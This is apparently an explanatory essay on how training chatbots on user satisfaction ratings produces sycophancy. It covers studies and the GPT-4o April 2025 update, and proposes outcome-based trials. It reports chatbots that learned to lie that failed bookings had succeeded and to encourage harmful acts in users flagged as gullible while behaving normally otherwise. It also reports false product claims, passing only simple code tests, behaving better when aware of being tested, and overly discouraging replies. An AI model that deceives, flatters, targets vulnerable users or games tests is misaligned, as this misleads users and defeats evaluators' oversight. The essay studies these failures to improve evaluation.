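In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a trip or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate an honest report of the error badly. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began telling users their booking had gone through. In another set, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and they rated the chatbot well if they did it and enjoyed it. The trained chatbot told an organ-transplant patient that missing one dose of his medicine wouldn't make a big difference.

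The researchers then made only some of the users exploitable. The chatbot could see notes on each user's earlier conversations, which described some users as gullible and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users gave exploitable feedback, the chatbot learned to behave badly with them and normally with everyone else. In one example, a man asked for help with his anger at home and at work. The chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his stress when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his family and staff were weak and to blame when the notes described him as gullible.

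In a real product, such a small group would hardly affect the average rating. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the behaviour either. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot scored about the same on these tests after training as before.

The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour without a malicious developer or a large group of exploitable users. It doesn't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers told the simulated users how to react. The notes also made the gullible users easy to spot. In further tests, where half of the users were exploitable, the chatbot could also learn from subtler cues, though sometimes slightly less easily. A chatbot that remembers its users has the information it would need to identify the exploitable ones.

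### Claims that stop tracking the facts

An assistant can also mislead users without working out anything about them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in an artificial online shop, where an assistant helped customers find a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it didn't, or had no information. Customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest product has the feature they want.

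Researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF tuned it for users' immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified the assistant's claims.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the assistant's claims were less informative to customers. Before RLHF, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. This likelihood ratio fell to 1.4 after RLHF. If half of the products have the feature, the chance that the assistant's claim is true fell from 88% to 59%.

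The assistant's claims apparently didn't result from a loss of knowledge, so more knowledge wouldn't correct them. Liang and colleagues asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and measured the probability it gave each answer. After RLHF, it claimed features far more often, even when it gave them a low probability.

These customers were fictional, and a shop creates an unusually strong incentive to make false claims because a false claim pleases the customer immediately and disappoints only after the purchase. But for much of the advice people seek from chatbots, a false answer can also please them at first and disappoint them later.

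### Whose ratings count

A model trained on voluntary ratings reflects the preferences of the users who choose to leave them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users ask practical questions and 1% of them rate the answer, while the other 100 come for companionship and 20% of them leave a rating. The first group leaves 9 ratings and the second leaves 20, so a tenth of the users supply more than two-thirds of the ratings. Training on those ratings makes the chatbot warmer, also for users who only want a spreadsheet formula. These numbers are invented, but Han and colleagues found that the rare hearts users gave Meta's assistant came disproportionately from companionship and personal writing.

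Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't correct this, and inviting volunteers may make it worse. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes let users who want to give feedback try a model before release. These users might notice things that ordinary users miss, but they aren't a typical sample.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. A user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while a separate rater is less likely to hold the same belief. This is plausible and fits Schulman's concern about prompt writers as raters, but the researchers did not test it. Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

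Public leaderboards also depend on volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. Companies use the rankings to choose and advertise models, and sometimes train on the votes. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are mostly anonymous and untrained, and perhaps spend only a minute on each vote. Their reading experiment supports this objection, since a model trained to win Arena votes gained 9.4 points in approval but almost no accuracy.

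Style alone can earn an answer votes. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved of flawed answers for being long or assertive. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of public question-and-answer sites. The model produced longer answers of lower quality.

Even a slight preference for a style can change a ranking. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but voters choose the one with longer answers 55% of the time. That gives it a lead of about 35 points on the Elo scale, which leaderboards commonly use. This lead wouldn't put a bad model above an excellent one, but it could easily decide the order of nearly equal models, and companies often advertise that order. Some of the preference may be deserved, because a well-organised answer is easier to use.

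### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT, a product used by hundreds of millions of people, became more sycophantic after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well to it.

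The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said the decision to release the update was wrong.

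OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was more cautious in its fuller account of 2 May, where it said that the update had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and had added fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked helpful by itself, but that together they might have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

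The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI published no comparison of versions with and without that signal, and no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became. Both accounts also come from the company that made the mistake, although it had little to gain by admitting that its tests had failed.

The case is clearer evidence about testing than about training. If a company rewards a model for thumbs-up and then tests it by counting thumbs-up, the model will tend to pass whatever behavior it learned, including flattery. The testers' unease was useful because it came from a source other than those ratings. User feedback also helped expose the problem within days, so the case doesn't show that users were simply fooled. People who liked individual replies may have objected once they noticed how agreeable the model was to everyone.

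### Thumbs-down ratings and mixed signals

Companies reasonably reply that they don't train on approval alone and that complaints are often accurate. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user is unlikely to press it for a formula that works. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that negative judgements are a sounder basis for training than preferences. It argues that when people choose the better of two answers, they mix up how good an answer is with how much it agrees with them, and that more preference data can't fix this.

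This seems right for many practical requests, but users can also give a thumbs-down to an honest answer. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a simulated user rated the chatbot badly after it correctly reported that a booking had failed, and the bad rating trained it to lie. A user with a weak business plan might likewise give a thumbs-down to the criticism she most needs.

Mixing signals is the more promising part of the reply. In the model of benefit plus appeal, suppose a company's main signal equals benefit plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best of 100 answers by this signal yields an expected benefit of 1.77. Suppose also that thumbs ratings are a worse signal because their appeal component has a standard deviation of 2.

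| Weight on thumbs ratings | Benefit of the picked answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1.77 |
| One-fifth | 1.87 |
| One-half | 1.67 |
| Four-fifths | 1.32 |

Giving the thumbs ratings a small weight helps, because their errors partly cancel those of the main signal, but a large weight does harm. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that an often useful signal contributed to a bad result by weakening a better one. Since companies rarely publish the weights, outsiders can't tell whether a company uses ratings sensibly just from knowing that it uses them.

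The extra signals also have to cover the behaviour that the ratings reward. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in exploitable users. Its scores on safety tests improved, which could have falsely reassured a developer.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked somewhat better. The booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wanted a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles might be tiring, the assistant agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This looked like ordinary advice rather than the harmful behaviour the filter was meant to remove.

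## Ways to check or replace satisfaction ratings

Filtering the training data doesn't change the ratings. Developers can also collect ratings later or from someone other than the user, measure benefit directly, or test a model for flattery before releasing it. These methods correct different faults, so a developer usually needs more than one.

### Rating after the outcome

A rating collected a week later can reflect how the advice turned out, but the user still has to guess what caused the outcome, as participants in the UK trial did. Many users also never reply to later requests for ratings.

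Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the results of a chatbot's advice so that raters could see them without waiting for the real ones. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating the result she expects, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. This no longer works if she learns the result before she rates.

They tested the idea mainly in an artificial online shop, much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*:

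1. A language model plays a customer who needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The customer asks the chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. With immediate feedback, the customer then says which of two chatbot conversations was better. With hindsight feedback, the customer first finds out whether the product has the feature.
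4. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

They scored benefit as −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if she bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, the score was 0.8 if she paid $1,500 for a television and the cheapest suitable one cost $1,200.

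A chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average benefit to simulated customers was −0.71, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback instead, the average benefit was 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots, built on a newer model.

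| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. But early satisfaction was correlated with benefit among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, and not significantly correlated among those who used the other. How closely ratings correlate with benefit can therefore depend on how the model was trained, so a developer who has checked the correlation once can't assume it will hold after the next update.

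The participants had no money at stake, and the researchers told them which feature to want. Also, only buyers learned how the chatbot's advice had turned out. Someone who bought nothing because the chatbot wrongly said that no product was suitable never found out about the error, and could stay satisfied indefinitely. Outside shopping, too, someone who still believes a chatbot's false claim a month later will probably give the chatbot the same rating as on the first day.

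Simulation works well for shopping because the outcomes depend on definite facts, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. Even when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, the average benefit was 0.12, not much below the 0.18 from a model ten times the size. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for lying. But training with a simulator that consistently overestimates how well people take frank messages would still teach a chatbot to recommend sending them.

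The researchers also work out how much a rater misses by looking only a limited time ahead. If each week's consequences count for a fraction γ of the previous week's, then

share of the possible value still to come after n weeks = γⁿ

With γ at 0.9, that share is 66% after four weeks and 6% after half a year. Four weeks is long enough to judge the purchase of a television, but rather short for judging a decision to cut ties with a sister.

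Hindsight training in the shop only slightly reduced flattery elsewhere. On a standard test of how often a model changes its answer to suit the user's preference, the original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 70.0%, and the hindsight-trained model scored 66.7%.

### Raters other than the user

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a stronger version of John Schulman's concern about who does the rating: "Sycophancy probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Schulman thought this especially likely when that person is the user, and he called the question important and understudied. A developer could study it by having users and strangers rate the same answers and checking which group's ratings better predict outcomes for the users.

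Ratings from strangers should reward personal flattery less, but they can still reward errors that sound convincing.

Experts catch more of those errors. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, which Lambert finds understandable because AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores and distrust gut feelings. OpenAI has since promised to block a release if testers' impressions suggest problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

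Expert graders are expensive, and they bring the preferences of their profession. A doctor may reward caution and completeness in an answer that a frightened patient can't follow. Expertise also doesn't extend to the particular people in a user's life. A family therapist grading advice about a user's quarrel with a sister knows a lot about quarrels but has no firsthand knowledge of the sister.

AI graders are cheap enough to check every answer, and developers can give them written principles, such as not to praise work more than it deserves. But an AI grader that has only the user's information makes the same mistakes as the user. For example, a language model played the customers who gave the harmful shop assistant near-perfect ratings. Graders are more useful when developers also give them information the user lacked, such as the product details or the other side of the dispute.

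Jiang and colleagues asked two small language models to judge from a single reply whether a chatbot had switched its verdict to please the user. The models were right 55% and 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models might do better, but before release a developer can check more reliably by comparing the chatbot's verdicts with and without the user's preference, as the researchers did.

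Graders who work from a list of criteria may reward long answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. Evaluators can correct for a bias like this only if they have noticed it. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' health questions, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of its newest flagship model, reports that Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before this correction. Subtracting about 3.5 points for the extra 1,185 characters lowers the score to 64.7.

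An AI grader may also share the biases of the model it grades. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of what Anthropic reported about that model came from Claude evaluating Claude. If training led both models to favor a confident tone, the grader is unlikely to mark it down.

Users know what they wanted better than any of these raters do. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this case for written comments. In the study, a model revised answers either with the user's feedback or from the conversation alone, which is a sensible way to find out what the feedback adds. A comment such as "I asked for a short email" is also more useful than a thumbs-down, because a developer can check whether it is true.

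### Measuring the outcome itself

For some requests, a developer can measure whether the user got what they needed instead of relying on their opinion. For example, a developer can run tests on code. But the tests have to cover what matters, or a model may learn to pass only the simplest ones, as one programming model did.

The natural way to measure learning is to test students later, without the chatbot. An essay score isn't enough, because students who had AI do the work lost their advantage within a week. For depression or anxiety, researchers use validated scales, which are questionnaires whose scores they have compared with clinicians' diagnoses. These are still self-reports, so a hopeful patient can answer too favourably, but she is reporting how often she has slept badly or felt low over the past two weeks, which is harder to confuse with liking the chatbot.

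User complaints can also be used to measure outcomes. OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported a factual error, gives a new model the same requests, and counts how often it repeats the error or makes another. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good use of user feedback because it measures errors rather than satisfaction, though it includes only conversations in which a user noticed an error.

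Many requests, such as those for advice about a quarrel, leaving a job or having a child, have no agreed measure of a good outcome. A developer can't tell whether a single piece of such advice was good, but it can compare how large groups of people fare after getting advice from different models.

### Tests before release

Much of what AI companies publish about flattery comes from pre-release tests. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

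The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may run sycophancy tests without publishing them, or report them under another heading, but the missing section makes the promise harder for outsiders to check. The company does report a related test, in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into an unhealthy emotional dependence over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to OpenAI's policy in 95.3% of its messages, which was better than GPT-5.5 (91.5%) but worse than GPT-5.4 (98.5%), so a newer model isn't always better. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so these figures don't measure how often dependence occurs in ordinary use.

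Anthropic publishes more about sycophancy. According to the press account *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), it uses an automated audit called Petri, which scores bad behaviour from 1 to 10 by how often it occurs and how serious it is. Opus 4.7 scored about as well as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Yet Anthropic's expert testers found that Opus 4.7 tended to give in when users pushed back. The scores didn't reflect this, just as GPT-4o's scores hadn't reflected what people noticed about that model.

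Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that tested only for flattery would have recorded only the improvement. It needs to test for both faults, because a chatbot that discourages every user takes no more account of their situations than one that encourages every user.

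Sonnet 5 also remarked more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will be too favourable. One way round this is to use real conversations. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used another model to label the replies for policy violations and misleading behaviour. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates for banned content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. A company could count flattering replies in the same way. But the conversation ends with the new reply, so the company can't see what the user would have done next.

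Release tests can also lead to fairly shallow fixes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It addressed this largely by changing the standing instructions it gives the models on its own website, which businesses that run the models in their own products may not use. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had similar results to Opus 4.8 on user well-being.

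All of these tests measure what a model writes, and they assume that less flattery benefits the user more. That assumption is plausible when someone shares a weak business plan, but much less certain when someone needs comfort.

### A trial of personal advice

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model update gives better personal advice. It recruits 4,800 adults who each have a problem they want help with. Each person first writes down what would count as an improvement. A computer then randomly assigns 1,600 people to the old model, 1,600 to the new one and 1,600 to no chatbot.

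Both models appear under the same name in the same interface, and the staff don't know who is using which. The third group knows it has no chatbot. Users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 straight after the conversation. Four weeks later, interviewers who don't know which group each person was in score everyone's progress towards their written goal from 0 to 100.

The company decides in advance that a 2-point difference in progress is large enough to matter, and that everyone counts in the group the computer put them in, even if they never opened the chatbot. Without the second rule, the company might compare keen users of one model with all users of another.

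These results are invented:

| | No chatbot | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | – | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average progress after four weeks (0 to 100) | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| Extra progress for each extra point of satisfaction, within the group | – | 4 | 4 |

The new model clearly scores higher on satisfaction. It scores 1 point lower on progress, and if individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 2.4 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

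Within each group, users who rated their conversation a point higher made 4 points more progress on average, though the correlation was only about 0.2. If the same relationship held between the groups, the new model's lead of 0.4 in satisfaction would have come with 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points more progress, but the confidence interval excludes a gain that large.

People therefore liked the new model more for a different reason than the one that linked satisfaction to better outcomes within each group. The new model may be warmer, for example, while people with easier problems might both enjoy the conversation more and solve the problem sooner, whichever model they got. An analyst who pooled all the chatbot users would miss this, because the correlation between satisfaction and outcomes across both groups is still about 0.19.

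The interval excludes a gain of 2 points, so the developer should conclude that the update does not improve personal advice by a worthwhile amount. A loss of 2 points is still possible, so the update may be harmful. A cautious company would keep the old model for personal advice until it had run a larger trial. The developer should also stop using satisfaction ratings to choose between these two versions, though low ratings may still help it find individual conversations that went badly.

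The groups using the two models did better than the group with no chatbot, by 3 points and 2 points. Some of that difference could come from expectation, because the third group knew it was getting no chatbot. The trial also compared only one pair of models. To learn whether the model with higher satisfaction ratings is generally the better one, the company would have to repeat the trial over many updates and see how often users of the more popular version also made more progress.

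### Cost, privacy and who decides

Measuring outcomes takes many more people than measuring satisfaction. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the company would need in each group about 100 people for the 0.4-point gap in satisfaction, about 1,570 for a 2-point difference in progress, and about 6,300 for a 1-point difference. Paying 4,800 people £20 each would cost £96,000, which a large AI company can easily afford.

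The delay is a bigger obstacle, because a company can finish an A/B test in a week. But OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, so it could feasibly have run a trial for each. Small companies, and any company testing frequent minor changes, would have to rely on cheaper tests, ideally ones whose results predicted outcomes in earlier trials.

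Following people for weeks also means linking their private conversations to what later happens to them. Participants can consent for themselves but not for the people they discuss, such as a sister whose side of a quarrel an interviewer would record. Interviewers can limit the intrusion by recording only a progress score and deleting the details. Asking permission can also bias the results, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. When OpenAI replayed old conversations, it used only those of users who allow it to train on their data, so its estimates may not hold for other users.

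Withholding the chatbot from a third of participants is easy to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, and those participants can have access once the trial ends. They can still turn to friends, doctors and other chatbots during the trial, so the company should ask what help they used. Nobody in danger should go without support for the sake of a comparison, so the company should direct anyone at risk of suicide to proper care and leave them out of the trial. For conditions with an established treatment, the comparison group should get that treatment.

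Liang and colleagues chose simulated hindsight partly because it avoids exposing anyone to bad advice. But companies already expose millions of people to untested changes in an AI system's personality whenever they release an update. A trial with consent and a safety plan seems much easier to defend than these releases.

Participants who write down their own goals make most of the decision about what counts as benefit, which partly answers the worry about paternalism. But people can set goals that are bad for them or for others. For example, a man may want to win an argument with his wife, and a chatbot that helps him win will score well. The company could add a few measures that nearly everyone would accept, such as symptoms of depression or whether participants still speak to the people they mentioned. It should publish these measures before the trial begins, so that it can't later pick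 whichever one makes its product look best.

People disagree about whether companies can be trusted to run such a trial. Jiang and colleagues think that commercial developers have little incentive to eliminate sycophancy, because it keeps users engaged. But Lambert reports that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies told him they weren't thinking about keeping users hooked at all. He may be right about their motives, but the GPT-4o update shows that a company can reward flattery without intending to. Whoever is right, the result would be easier to believe if an outside body ran the trial and chose the measures together with users.
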